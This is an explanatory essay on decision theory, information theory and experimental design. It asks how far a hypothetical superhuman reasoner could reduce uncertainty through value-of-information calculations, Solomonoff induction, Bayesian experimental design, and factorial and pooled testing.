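# Value of information, experimentation speed and sample-efficient inference: how far a superhuman agent could reduce uncertainty before acting

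## What information is worth before acting

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the value of information is the amount by which an agent's expected outcome improves if the agent learns something before choosing. Statisticians developed the concept around the middle of the twentieth century for practical problems, such as whether to accept a batch of purchased parts, or whether a clinic should adopt a new drug or keep testing it. The same arithmetic applies whether the agent is a purchasing manager or a machine that reasons far better than any human.

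An agent that does not know how the world will respond to its actions can think harder about what it already knows, run a model of the situation, try something on a small scale, or simply act and find out. Thinking and simulating take time and computing power, testing takes materials and waiting, and acting on a wrong guess can do irreversible harm. A superhuman reasoner would presumably find the thinking easy. How much uncertainty it could remove before acting depends on how much of the difficulty of learning comes from the thinking.

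### Information has to change a choice

Suppose an agent must decide whether to deploy a device that either works or fails. The agent's prior, the probability it assigns before seeing new evidence, is 0.6 that the device works. Deploying a working device gains 100, deploying a faulty one loses 200, and not deploying gains nothing. The expected value of deploying is therefore 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so the agent doesn't deploy. It would deploy only if the probability of success were above two thirds, where the expected gain equals the expected loss.

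*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) defined the value of a piece of information as the utility gained by changing one's prior choice in response to it. If the choice doesn't change, the value is zero. Perfect information about the device is thus worth 60. The agent would otherwise leave the device in the box, so it gains 100 if it learns that the device works, which has probability 0.6, and nothing if it learns that the device is faulty. *Information Value Theory* (Howard, 1966) describes the same quantity as the amount a bidder for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to learn the lowest competing bid.

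Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the agent can test the device on a bench for a week, and the result is correct 90% of the time, whether the device works or is faulty. The bench test is a proxy, a quicker measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest, which here is how the device behaves over years of use. A favourable result has a probability of 0.58 (0.54 from working devices and 0.04 from faulty ones), and it raises the probability that the device works to 0.93. The agent deploys the device after a favourable result and does nothing after an unfavourable one, so the test is worth 0.54 × 100 − 0.04 × 200 = 46. If materials cost 10 and the week's delay costs another 20, the net gain is 16.

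By the same calculation, a free simulation that is right 70% of the time is worth 18, but one that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing. A favourable result from the weaker simulation would raise the probability of success from 0.60 to about 0.65, which is still below the two thirds needed to justify using the device, so the agent would leave it unused whatever the simulation showed.

The agent can also simulate first with the 70% model and pay for the bench test only if the simulation is favourable. After a favourable simulation, the device has a 0.78 chance of working and the bench test is worth about 32, slightly more than its price of 30. After an unfavourable simulation, the test would be worth only 23, so the agent skips it. If the simulation and the test err independently, this plan nets 19.2, more than any of the other plans.

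| What the agent does | Expected gain before costs | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the device in its box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploys it untested | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Simulates, then decides | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Tests, then decides | 46 | 30 | 16 |
| Simulates, and tests only after a favourable result | 35.4 | 16.2 | 19.2 |
| Learns the truth at no cost | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The best plan depends on the proviso that the errors are independent. If the bench test goes wrong only in cases where the simulation does too, perhaps because both rest on the same mistaken assumption about how the device will be used, the combined plan nets 17.8. The agent then does better to act on the simulation alone.

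Raiffa and Schlaifer also derived a ceiling on what an agent should spend on experiments. It should never spend more than it expects to lose by choosing immediately, and this expected loss is the value of perfect information. No experiment on the device can therefore justify a price above 60. The ceiling drops as evidence comes in. Once the agent has planned one bench test, only 14 of the original 60 remains to be gained, so it can reject any addition to the plan that costs more than 14 without working out what that addition would reveal.

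All of this assumes that the effects of experimenting and of acting can be measured in the same unit and added together. This assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. In one of Raiffa and Schlaifer's examples, the director of a clinic can measure both in patients cured, because a new drug leads to future cures and further experiments with it raise or lower the number of cures among the patients who take part. The two can no longer simply be added when an experiment changes which actions remain available afterwards.

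### When free information helps

Under certain conditions, a rational agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before choosing, so it has no reason to refuse a free simulation. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts that several people had already reached the result or something close to it: Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931, and Leonard Savage in 1954. They were trying to solve the old puzzle of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, when each is correct relative to its own evidence.

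The proof rests on the fact that choosing the best act for each result can never do worse than choosing one act for all results. The bench test of the device illustrates this, ignoring the test's cost. Weighted by the probabilities of the verdicts, deploying the device contributes 46 when the verdict is favourable and −66 when it is unfavourable, while doing nothing contributes 0 either way. An agent that sees the verdict first deploys only if it is favourable, so it expects 46. An agent that chooses blind expects 46 − 66 = −20 from deploying and 0 from doing nothing, so the best it can expect is 0. Seeing the result first is strictly better unless one act is best whatever the result, as with the 55% simulation.

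The guarantee holds only in expectation. An agent that follows the bench test has a 4% chance of deploying a faulty device because the test wrongly passed it, and so of losing 200. An agent that never tests avoids this loss because it never deploys.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow list the proof's assumptions. The agent maximises expected utility. It updates its beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule that its new probability for a hypothesis equals its old probability for that hypothesis given the evidence. Looking does not affect anything that determines whether the agent's acts succeed. "Free" means without any cost, including time and opportunity as well as money.

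They also give a counterexample in which free evidence does harm. A person may glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and can judge its position only to within one step on either side. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so the evidence favours "even" when the truth is "odd", and the reverse happens at every even position. The person is then offered two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the number is odd and the other paying a dollar if it is even. Someone who hasn't looked sensibly declines both, but someone who has looked always buys the losing one.

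The case works because the person cannot tell exactly which evidence they received. Anyone who knew that the glance had left only 52, 53 and 54 open could infer that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow concede that this description of the case is open to dispute, but argue that a supposed platitude should not depend on how the dispute is settled. They are probably right. Still, the problem should be rare for an agent that works from logged instrument readings, because the agent can identify a logged reading, however noisy it is. Noise alone does not undermine the theorem, which Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends to agents whose observations leave them less than certain of what they saw. But Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem fails for agents whose beliefs are too vague to express as a single number, under the plausible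 existing decision theories that allow such beliefs.

A more practical worry is that an agent calculates the value of information from its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the evidence warrants a probability of 0.6 that the device works, but the agent believes it is 0.9. It now expects to gain 70 by deploying at once, and it values even perfect information at only 20. It decides the bench test isn't worth running, deploys, and loses 20 on average. Overconfidence leads the agent to the wrong choice and also removes its reason to run the test that would have corrected it. A more intelligent agent avoids this mistake only if it is also well calibrated.

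The calculation also leaves out possibilities that the agent has not thought of. Raiffa and Schlaifer acknowledged that analysis starts with a "purely intuitive selection" of the courses of action worth considering. A contributor to *Value of Information*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about choosing a career: listing the options is probably harder than picking among them, and before doing any research one cannot predict very well what it will turn up. The first experiments in an unfamiliar field often mainly produce a better list of hypotheses, which the formula has no good way to value.

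### What faster thought makes cheaper

Good's theorem has a corollary that favours fast reasoners. Good argued that consulting one's own records is itself an observation, so an agent should keep consulting them as long as the effort is negligible. Human scientists can't follow this advice fully, because nobody can read everything that might be relevant before each decision. An agent that could read and cross-check a whole literature in an afternoon could come much closer. Faster thought most directly reduces the time needed for analysis, which includes designing tests, interpreting results, building simulations and noticing what old data already imply.

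Faster thinking can shorten only part of the delay. It can reduce the time spent on planning and analysis, but not the latency of the experiment, which is the time from starting it to having its result. Suppose that planning and analysis make up a quarter of the delay in the device example, and that the agent cuts this to zero. The cost of the test falls from 30 to 25, and the best plan nets 21.9 instead of 19.2. This is a modest gain for an infinite speed-up in thinking. The same speed-up would matter far more in a field where experiments finish in seconds and scientists spend months arguing over them.

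The cost of materials stays at 10 in the example. An agent may think of a cheaper test, but that would be a different test, and the agent would still have to pay for the parts.

Acting can be a better experiment than testing if the agent can survive a failure, but the risk of irreversible damage can make it better to test first. Suppose ten more devices of the same design are waiting behind the first, and all of them will work if the first one does. Deploying the first device untested then has an expected value of 580, including the ten that follow, compared with 556 for running the bench test first. Deploying untested is better here because it shows for certain whether the design works, whereas the bench test would reject some good designs. If a failure lost 2,000 instead of 200, deploying untested would have an expected value of −140, compared with 484 for testing first.

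Finally, a test can change the thing it measures. It can wear out a component, disturb an ecosystem or tip off a rival, and each of these violates the condition in Good's theorem that observing must not change the stakes. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* uses game theory to analyze the case of a rival, in which an experiment on nature may change how competitors behave, so that states of the world are no longer independent of the agent's actions. In the device example, if a competitor notices the bench test and its response cuts the gain from a working device to 70, the test is worth 29.8, slightly less than it costs. A very capable agent might conceal its tests better or foresee the reaction, but it would still have to predict how other people behave, which is often one of the things it was uncertain about.

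### Three ways to know more

An agent can learn more before acting by choosing better tests, running them faster or in parallel, or inferring more from each observation. These abilities have different limits, though people often group them together as intelligence.

Choosing better tests includes deciding when not to test. In the device example, an agent that simulates first and skips the bench test after a bad result gains 3.2 over one that always tests. The gain can be much larger in richer problems, because one well-chosen experiment may replace many careless ones.

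An agent can experiment faster by raising throughput, the number of experiments completed in a given time, or by cutting latency, the time each experiment takes to produce a result. With enough equipment, it can raise throughput by running many experiments at once, but this doesn't reduce latency. The total delay then depends on the number of rounds, where a round is a set of experiments that start together and whose results the agent reads before designing the next set. Three copies of the bench test cost 30 in materials and 20 in delay if run in one round, but 90 in total if run in successive rounds. Neither plan beats a single test here. The majority result of three tests is right about 97% of the time, but even in one round the two extra copies cost 20, and a single test leaves only 14 to be gained. Cutting latency would help much more, since a single test with an immediate result would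 net 36.

An agent that draws more from each observation gets a more accurate verdict from the same run. If closer analysis of the bench data raised the accuracy from 90% to 95%, the test would be worth 53 and would net 23. Even a perfectly accurate verdict would net only 30, and it may be unattainable because the data may not contain enough information. These figures depend on the numbers chosen for the device, and in another problem inference could easily matter more than speed.

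Small changes can decide whether an experiment is worth running. If the free simulation were right 72% of the time instead of 70%, the bench test would no longer be worth running, and the agent should act on the simulation alone. If the bench test cost 20 instead of 30, the agent would always run it, and the simulation would add nothing. Disagreement about how far intelligence can substitute for experience is largely disagreement about which of these two situations is typical.

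On one view, existing observations contain far more information than humans have extracted from them, so a much better reasoner could use them to build accurate models and run experiments only for the few questions that remain.

The opposing view is that data is the limiting factor. Many important facts have left no trace in existing records, so even a perfect reasoner would have to gather new data, and would wait as long as anyone else for cells to grow, materials to wear out and people to respond.

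## How much any reasoner can learn from given data

Information theory limits how much any reasoner, human or not, can learn from a fixed set of observations. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Better thinking about existing data can at most close the gap between what human scientists now learn from it and this limit.

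### Halving the possibilities

Six yes-or-no questions can identify any whole number between 0 and 63. The first question is whether the number is above 31, and each later question halves the numbers that remain. By the same method, 30 questions can identify one hypothesis among a billion equally likely ones, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. No other way of choosing the questions needs noticeably fewer on average. The lecture slides for *ORIE 4742*, a course on information theory and Bayesian machine learning, give the general rule that the average information in an observation never exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. A yes-or-no answer has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit on average.

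A single yes-or-no answer can carry more than one bit, but a reasoner can't expect it to. If "yes" has a probability of one in eight, hearing it brings three bits, because it removes seven eighths of the probability. "No" then brings only 0.19 bits, and the average is 0.54. *That Alien Message*, a parable about superhuman intelligence by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, expresses the same limit by saying that nobody can expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

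A weaker reasoner, whose questions or inferences remove only a quarter of the remaining hypotheses each time, needs 73 observations to get from a billion hypotheses to one, compared with 30 for the ideal reasoner. For a trillion hypotheses, the weaker reasoner needs 97 and the ideal one 40. Both numbers grow with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so the ratio between them stays at about 2.4. Learning more from each observation therefore gains a constant factor here, which could still matter a great deal. If each observation takes a month, the ideal reasoner narrows a billion hypotheses to one in two and a half years, and the weaker one takes six.

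The factor depends on how wasteful the weaker reasoner was. One that ruled out only 1% of the remaining hypotheses with each observation would need 2,062 observations, about 69 times the ideal number. Yudkowsky thinks that even Einstein fell enormously short of the ideal, and illustrates this with a much-disputed example of a falling apple. We can't tell from this arithmetic whether he is right, because nobody knows how many hypotheses human scientists rule out per observation.

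Halving the possibilities also requires a question that splits them evenly, and there may not be one. *ORIE 4742* contrasts the number game with a game where one player hides a submarine in one square of an eight-by-eight grid. There are again 64 possibilities, but a player who can only ask about one square at a time needs about 32 questions on average to find the submarine, instead of six. A perfect reasoner would do no better, since every untried square is equally likely to hide the submarine.

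Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, studied when a reasoner can avoid this. His procedure always picks the question that splits the surviving hypotheses most evenly. He proved that it finds the truth within a constant multiple of the ideal number of questions if two conditions hold. Roughly, the first is that any question can be reached from any other in small steps, with the answer changing under only a few hypotheses at each step, and the second is that no hypothesis implies the same answer to nearly every question. The submarine game fails the second condition, because under every hypothesis the answer to 63 of the 64 questions is "no".

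### Noise

Real observations are sometimes wrong, which reduces how much an agent can learn from each one. An agent that gives the device from the earlier example a 0.6 chance of working starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether it works. The bench test, which is right 90% of the time, has an expected information gain of 0.51 bits. This is the average reduction in uncertainty that the agent can predict before running the test. The expected gain is 0.11 bits for the simulation that is right 70% of the time. It is 0.007 bits even for the worthless 55% simulation, because bits measure how much an agent learns, not how useful it is.

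Suppose each answer in the search through a billion hypotheses has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Each answer then provides at most 0.53 bits, so even an ideal reasoner needs about 55 answers to be nearly sure of the truth. The agent could ask each of the 30 questions nine times and take the majority answer, which would get all 30 right about 97% of the time but require 270 questions. Nowak describes a better method, in which the agent keeps a score for every hypothesis and lowers the scores of those that disagree with each answer, without discarding any. Under the same conditions as before, the number of questions this method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

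Better inference could reduce the number of questions needed from 270 to 55, a factor of about five, but no further. If 45% of the answers were wrong, even an ideal reasoner would need about 4,000 questions.

The same limit appears in the formula that statisticians use to plan trials. Suppose that a trial compares the average outcome in two groups. The researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists, and they want an 80% chance (the "power" of the trial) of detecting a real one. The number of subjects needed in each group is

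n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

where δ is the difference they hope to detect and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual outcomes scatter. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the formula gives 392 subjects per group. Because the ratio σ/δ enters as a square, halving the noise cuts this to 98, and halving the difference raises it to 1,568.

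For bell-shaped data with a known spread, no test that treats both directions alike can achieve the same error rates with fewer subjects. To do better, a reasoner needs other information. If it already knows that the treatment can't make patients worse, it can test in one direction only, which takes about 309 subjects per group instead of 392. If it has a measurement of each patient from before the trial, it can subtract the part of the variation in outcomes that this measurement predicts. When the earlier measurement has a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome, the two-direction test needs about 200 subjects per group instead of 392. If the medical records contain a predictor that human statisticians had missed, a very good reasoner might find it.

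### Lost detail and repeated evidence

According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, however an agent analyzes a set of data, its conclusion can't contain more information about the facts it concerns than the data did. This holds as long as the agent uses nothing else that depends on those facts.

Suppose an engineer running the bench test records the device's vibration a thousand times a second for a week, writes "pass" in the log and deletes the recording. A better analyst could have learned more from the recording than the engineer did, but no analyst can recover that information from the word "pass". How much a superhuman reasoner could learn from old research therefore depends heavily on whether people kept the raw measurements or only the summaries.

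The inequality also applies to simulations, so a simulation that an agent builds from its own knowledge can't contain more information about the world than that knowledge does. The 70% simulation in the device example was still worth 18 because the agent had not yet worked out what its knowledge implied. A perfect reasoner would already have included those implications in its prior and would gain nothing by running the simulation. Any real agent can substitute computation for observation until it has drawn all the consequences of what it knows. After that, it can learn more about the world only from new observations.

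Observations also add less information when they repeat one another, and an exact copy of a measurement adds none. Suppose that many readings come from the same instrument and share its calibration error, so that the errors in any two readings have a correlation of 0.1. The average of n readings is then only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + 0.1(n − 1)) independent ones. A hundred readings are equivalent to 9.2 independent ones, a thousand to 9.9, and a million to slightly less than ten. Ten readings from ten separate instruments of the same quality would give a more accurate average, so a very large archive can hold surprisingly little evidence about a particular question.

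*That Alien Message* adds the limiting case that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated in every world the reasoner considers possible. But correlations can be very indirect, and a good reasoner may find some that others would never think to look for.

### When two explanations fit for ever

Some questions cannot be settled with a certain kind of data, however much of it the agent collects. Statisticians say the answer is not identifiable from such data.

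Suppose devices that run hot also vibrate more. Heat might loosen the bearings, or loose bearings might cause friction and heat. If each quantity is measured in standard deviations from its average and the correlation is 0.6, then under the first explanation vibration equals 0.6 times temperature plus independent noise. Under the second, temperature equals 0.6 times vibration plus independent noise. If the quantities and the noise follow bell curves, these two models give exactly the same probability to every set of readings. An agent that starts with even odds between them will therefore still have even odds however many devices it observes.

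The difference matters once the agent considers fitting a cooler to reduce the vibration, which would work under the first model but not the second. To test them, it can heat some devices to two standard deviations above the average temperature. Their vibration should rise by 1.2 standard deviations under the first model and stay the same under the second. With ten heated devices, the two predictions would be about four standard errors apart, which is usually enough to decide between models that even a billion passive observations could not distinguish.

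Passive data may still help a reasoner tell the two models apart if the noise doesn't follow a bell curve, or if the records show which change came first. But the reasoner has to assume something about the noise, or about the absence of hidden common causes, and the same data may not be able to confirm that assumption.

### The ideal learner

The limits so far apply to a list of hypotheses drawn up in advance. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that needs no such list because it covers every hypothesis a computer can express.

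The reasoner encodes its observations as a string of zeros and ones. It considers every program, in some fixed programming language, whose output begins with that string. A program of L bits gets a weight of 2^−L, so each additional bit halves the weight and shorter programs count for more. To predict the next bit, the reasoner separately adds up the weights of the programs that output 0 next and those that output 1. When the bit arrives, it discards the programs that got it wrong.

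This method is known as Solomonoff induction. If a deterministic law generates the observations and the shortest program for it is K bits long, the reasoner makes at most K mistakes, however long it goes on predicting. The weights of all the programs add up to at most one. Whenever the reasoner predicts the wrong bit, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that it must now discard. After m mistakes, at most 2^−m of the weight is left. The true program is never wrong, so its weight of 2^−K must still be there, and m can't be greater than K.

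*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a finer bound. The probabilities that the reasoner gives to the wrong bit at each step add up to at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69 K, where K is the number of bits needed to write down the law. For a 1,000-bit law, the total is at most about 693 over an infinite future.

A similar result holds for laws that involve chance. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes it as the key justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. The reasoner's probabilities approach the true ones, and the expected total of the squared differences between them again stays below about 0.69 K, plus a constant. This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because if K is 1,000, and ignoring the constant, the reasoner could still be off by more than 0.1 on as many as 69,300 occasions, compared with at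 most 1,000 mistakes under a deterministic law.

These bounds are the best mathematical argument that very little data could be enough. They depend only on the length of the law, and the basic laws of physics are short. If those laws fit into a few thousand bits, an ideal reasoner would have to be surprised at most a few thousand times before it could predict whatever follows from them, and a single camera frame contains far more bits than that. Yudkowsky relies on this when he argues that the theoretical limit is far above what a civilisation of brilliant physicists would achieve.

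However, the program must generate everything the reasoner observes, including particular facts that no general law implies. The laws of metal fatigue may be short, but they don't determine where the microscopic cracks are in a particular device, and the description of those cracks counts towards K. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence that repeats one image for ever. Its complexity may be about a million bits, so the bound allows for around a million errors. The reasoner has to see the image to learn what is in it, but it then learns almost at once that the image repeats and makes almost no more errors, because the rest of the program only has to copy the image.

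### Why the ideal is not a recipe

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. It would require running infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the next bit, and no general method can identify all of these in advance. Rathmanner and Hutter treat it as a gold standard to approximate. They compare it to perfect chess, which is also far out of reach, although the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a much shallower search. They concede that existing approximations to it are either infeasible or fairly crude.

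A second difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, asks what should follow a run of ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, "print zeros for ever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones", so the method assigns a higher probability to another zero. But one can design a language in which the second program is shorter, and the method then assigns a higher probability to a one. The theory has no criterion for deciding which language is the natural one.

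The usual reply is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. One language can imitate another with a translation program of fixed length, so changing the language changes the bound on errors only by a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff induction eventually succeeds even with a terrible choice of language. Neth accepts this for Solomonoff induction itself but points out that computable approximations do not always converge on the same predictions. The guarantee therefore holds only for a method that no machine can run. That seems right as a point about proofs, though an approximation without a guarantee may still work very well in practice.

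The constant is the more serious problem when estimating how much data an agent needs. Suppose the translation program is 500 bits long, so that a poor choice of language could cause up to 500 additional mistakes. An agent watching a video stream would get through them in a moment, but one that learns a single yes-or-no outcome from each five-year trial would need 2,500 years if it ran the trials one after another. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out more generally, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that if the shortest program is longer than the data, the bound allows a mistake on every prediction.

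Rathmanner and Hutter suggest placing all existing scientific knowledge in front of the new data, so that the string is long and the choice of language hardly matters. This is sensible, and an agent that has read the whole scientific literature would be doing something like it. But such an agent is no longer learning from very little data, because it needs few new observations only when it can combine them with the enormous number it already has.

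The guarantee also covers only what the reasoner observes, and an agent sees only the results of the actions it chooses. Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's method to predict the consequences of its actions and then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter gave it a prior under which the world behaves normally while the agent follows a fixed routine, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. While the agent keeps to the routine, everything it sees is equally probable in this punishing world and the normal one, so its observations never lower the probability it gives to the punishing world. An agent that gives the punishing world a probability of 99% will stick to the routine as long as it expects the routine to yield more than 1% of the maximum reward.

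The difficulty is the same as with heat and vibration, except that the agent now has a reason never to run the experiment that would resolve it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a bad prior can keep AIXI from eventually acting optimally in some computable environments, contrary to an earlier conjecture. One remedy Leike and Hutter mention is to make the agent explore more than its own expectations would justify. Exploring takes time and sometimes does damage, so this remedy brings back the delay and damage that better prediction was supposed to avoid.

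### Which limits can move

A fixed set of observations limits what any analysis can learn. No reasoner can remove noise that left no separate trace in the data, restore a deleted recording, or use the data to choose between models that assign the same probability to all of it. A better reasoner can get closer to these limits, and in fields with large archives of raw data, there may be much more to learn before reaching them.

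A better prior reduces how much an agent must learn from the data. If the agent has good reason to narrow a billion hypotheses down to a thousand, ten ideal observations are enough to identify the right one. Even the weaker reasoner, which removes only a quarter of the remaining hypotheses with each observation, needs just 25, while an ideal reasoner starting from the full billion needs 30. In this example, the better prior helps more than perfect inference does. But if the true hypothesis is not among the thousand, no amount of evidence about them will reveal it. A good shortlist usually comes from earlier observations of similar things, so it helps most in fields that resemble ones the agent already knows.

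Better instruments can increase the amount of information each observation provides. A gauge with 1,024 distinguishable readings can carry up to ten bits, so three well-chosen readings could in principle provide as much information as 30 yes-or-no answers. In the trial with 392 subjects per group, halving the noise would reduce the number needed in each group by 294, but a better instrument can achieve this only if the noise comes from the measurement. If it comes from real differences in how patients respond to the treatment, the trial will need as many patients as before.

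If two models agree on everything an agent can passively observe, the agent can tell them apart only by intervening. A more intelligent agent can choose a better intervention because it can work out exactly where the models disagree. For example, it could heat ten devices instead of testing hundreds at random, but it would still have to wait for the heat to loosen their bearings.

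## How experiments can be made fewer, faster and parallel

An agent that has learned all it can from existing data has to run experiments, and the time this takes depends largely on how often it must stop and wait for a result. If no round can start before the previous one has finished, then

project time = number of rounds × (thinking time per round + latency)

Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of experiments, and human scientists spend 2 days planning each round and 5 days waiting for its results. The project takes 20 × 7 = 140 days. An agent that thinks a thousand times faster plans each round in about three minutes, but it still spends 100 days waiting for results. If it also needs only 5 rounds, it finishes in about 25 days. Cutting the number of rounds saves more time here than thinking faster, since human scientists who needed only 5 rounds would finish in 35 days.

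| Days the project takes | 20 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days of thought, 5 days of latency | 140 | 35 |
| Almost instant thought, 5 days of latency | 100 | 25 |
| Almost instant thought, 1 day of latency | 20 | 5 |

*Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that an agent can use extra thought to find quicker experiments or to need fewer of them, so the supplement's own comparison with a shopping trip is too gloomy. In that comparison, a three-hour trip includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip only to 72 minutes, because the hour in the shop stays the same.

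One of its suggestions is to replace a slow, reliable test with many quick, less reliable ones. Suppose a 5-day test is right 95% of the time and a 1-day test only 75% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority verdict of nine quick tests is also right about 95% of the time. An agent that ran nine quick tests in parallel each round would finish the 20-round project in 20 days. But taking the majority doesn't remove a bias that all the quick tests share.

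The supplement also cites the Human Genome Project, which took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen and came in $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers kept improving their equipment and methods, and mapped most of the genome in the last two years. People can evidently raise throughput a great deal in the middle of a project, though this one still took more than a decade.

### Which experiment to run

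To manage with fewer rounds, an agent has to learn more from each one, so it needs a way to compare experiments before running them. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces the usual measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who in 1956 used information theory to compare experiments for someone whose only aim is to gain knowledge. The expected information gain of an experiment with design ξ is

EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, ξ)]

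where θ is the unknown quantity, y is the result, H is the uncertainty in bits, and E is the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For a list of hypotheses with probabilities p, H is the sum of −p × log₂ p, so even odds between two hypotheses amount to one bit.

In the earlier example, devices run hot and vibrate, either because heat loosens the bearings or because loose bearings cause heat. Suppose the agent gives the two explanations even odds, heats one device to two standard deviations above the average temperature, and records only whether the vibration is above the midpoint between the two predictions. The vibration will be above the midpoint with probability 0.77 if heat is the cause and 0.27 if it isn't. A reading above the midpoint raises the probability that heat is the cause to 0.74, which leaves 0.83 bits of uncertainty. A reading below it lowers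 the probability to 0.24, which leaves 0.79 bits. On average 0.81 bits remain, so the expected information gain is 0.19 bits. Heating the device to four standard deviations above the average would raise the expected gain from one run to 0.56 bits.

The gain also equals the agent's uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew θ. The vibration of an unheated device is hard to predict, but knowing the cause wouldn't make it any easier, so measuring it tells the agent nothing about the cause. The best experiments are those whose results the agent can't predict now but could predict confidently if it knew which hypothesis was true.

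*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) connects this measure with the value of information. If an experimenter states a probability for each hypothesis before and after an experiment, and is scored each time by the logarithm of the probability given to the true one, the expected improvement in the score equals the expected information gain. Bits are therefore the right unit for an agent that must make such forecasts.

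For a long time, the main obstacle to using the measure was the difficulty of calculating it, according to *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023). For each simulated result, the agent must estimate that result's overall probability, which usually takes a second layer of simulations inside the first. Halving the error in the estimate takes about eight times as much computation with the basic method and about four times as much with newer methods. Abundant, fast computation therefore helps directly with this part of experimental work.

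Choosing the most informative experiment at each step can still be a mistake. Calibrating an instrument reveals nothing about the sample, so an agent that always goes for the largest immediate gain never calibrates. Planning several steps ahead solves this but takes far more computation. Rainforth and colleagues describe deep adaptive design, which does most of the computation before the project starts. It trains a neural network on simulated experiments to choose each step for its effect on the total information from the whole sequence. The trained network then picks each real experiment almost instantly, and in trials it chose better experiments than the rule of maximizing immediate gain did.

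More computation doesn't help if the agent's model of the experiment is wrong. When a model assumes that one quantity rises in a straight line with another, the expected information gain is always highest at the extremes of the range, so an agent that maximized this gain would heat every device as far as the equipment allowed. If vibration stays flat at moderate temperatures and then jumps, the agent would never find out. Rainforth and colleagues warn that this way of choosing experiments can get stuck on similar designs and produce poor data, because the calculation includes uncertainty within the model but not uncertainty about the model itself. A better reasoner might suspect its model sooner and use some tests to check it, but it couldn't use the formula to decide how many.

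### Testing many things at once

When an agent runs several experiments in one round, it should choose them together. The standard approach, which *CO-BED* (2023) describes, treats the whole batch as one design and maximises the total information it provides. In the game of finding a number between 0 and 63, asking "Is it above 31?" six times provides only one bit in total. Asking about each of the number's six binary digits provides all six bits, so the player can find the number in one round.

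Good joint designs can also reduce noise. Suppose an agent weighs two objects on a two-pan balance whose readings have a random error with variance σ². If it weighs each object alone, each estimate has variance σ². With the same number of weighings, it can instead put both objects in the left pan for the first and move one to the right pan for the second. The first reading estimates the sum of the two weights, and the second estimates their difference. Half the total of the readings estimates the weight of the object that stayed in the left pan, half their difference estimates the weight of the object that moved, and each estimate has variance σ²/2.

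The statistician Harold Hotelling, building on work by Frank Yates, extended this to eight objects and eight weighings. Every weighing includes all eight objects, arranged so that any two are in the same pan four times and in opposite pans four times. To find the weight of one object, the agent adds the readings from weighings where the object was in the left pan, subtracts the other readings and divides by eight. The weights of the other seven objects cancel out, and the variance is 8σ²/64 = σ²/8. An agent that weighed the objects one at a time would need 64 weighings to get the same variance for each. No weighing depends on the result of another, so an agent with eight balances could do them all at once.

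This works because weights add up and, by assumption, the error doesn't grow with the load. When an agent studies several causes at once, the corresponding assumption is that they act separately. In 1946 Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published a design that estimates the effects of 11 factors, each with two settings, in 12 runs. Trying every combination would take 2,048 runs. Plackett and Burman assumed that interactions between the factors were negligible. If two ingredients of a drug work only in combination, someone who uses the design may wrongly credit part of their joint effect to a third ingredient.

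Pooled testing is a similar method for finding rare faults. In 1943 Robert Dorfman suggested mixing blood samples from men called up for the US army and testing the mixtures for syphilis. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, and only the members of positive pools need individual tests. If 1% of the men have the disease, testing in pools of 11 takes two rounds and an average of about 196 tests per thousand men.

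If exactly one item in 1,000 is faulty, ten tests are enough to find it. The agent numbers the items from 1 to 1,000 and writes each number in binary with ten digits. The first pool contains every item whose first digit is 1, the second pool contains every item whose second digit is 1, and so on. The agent writes 1 for each positive result and 0 for each negative one, which gives the faulty item's number in binary. Item 613, for example, is 1001100101 in binary, so if it is faulty, pools 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10 test positive.

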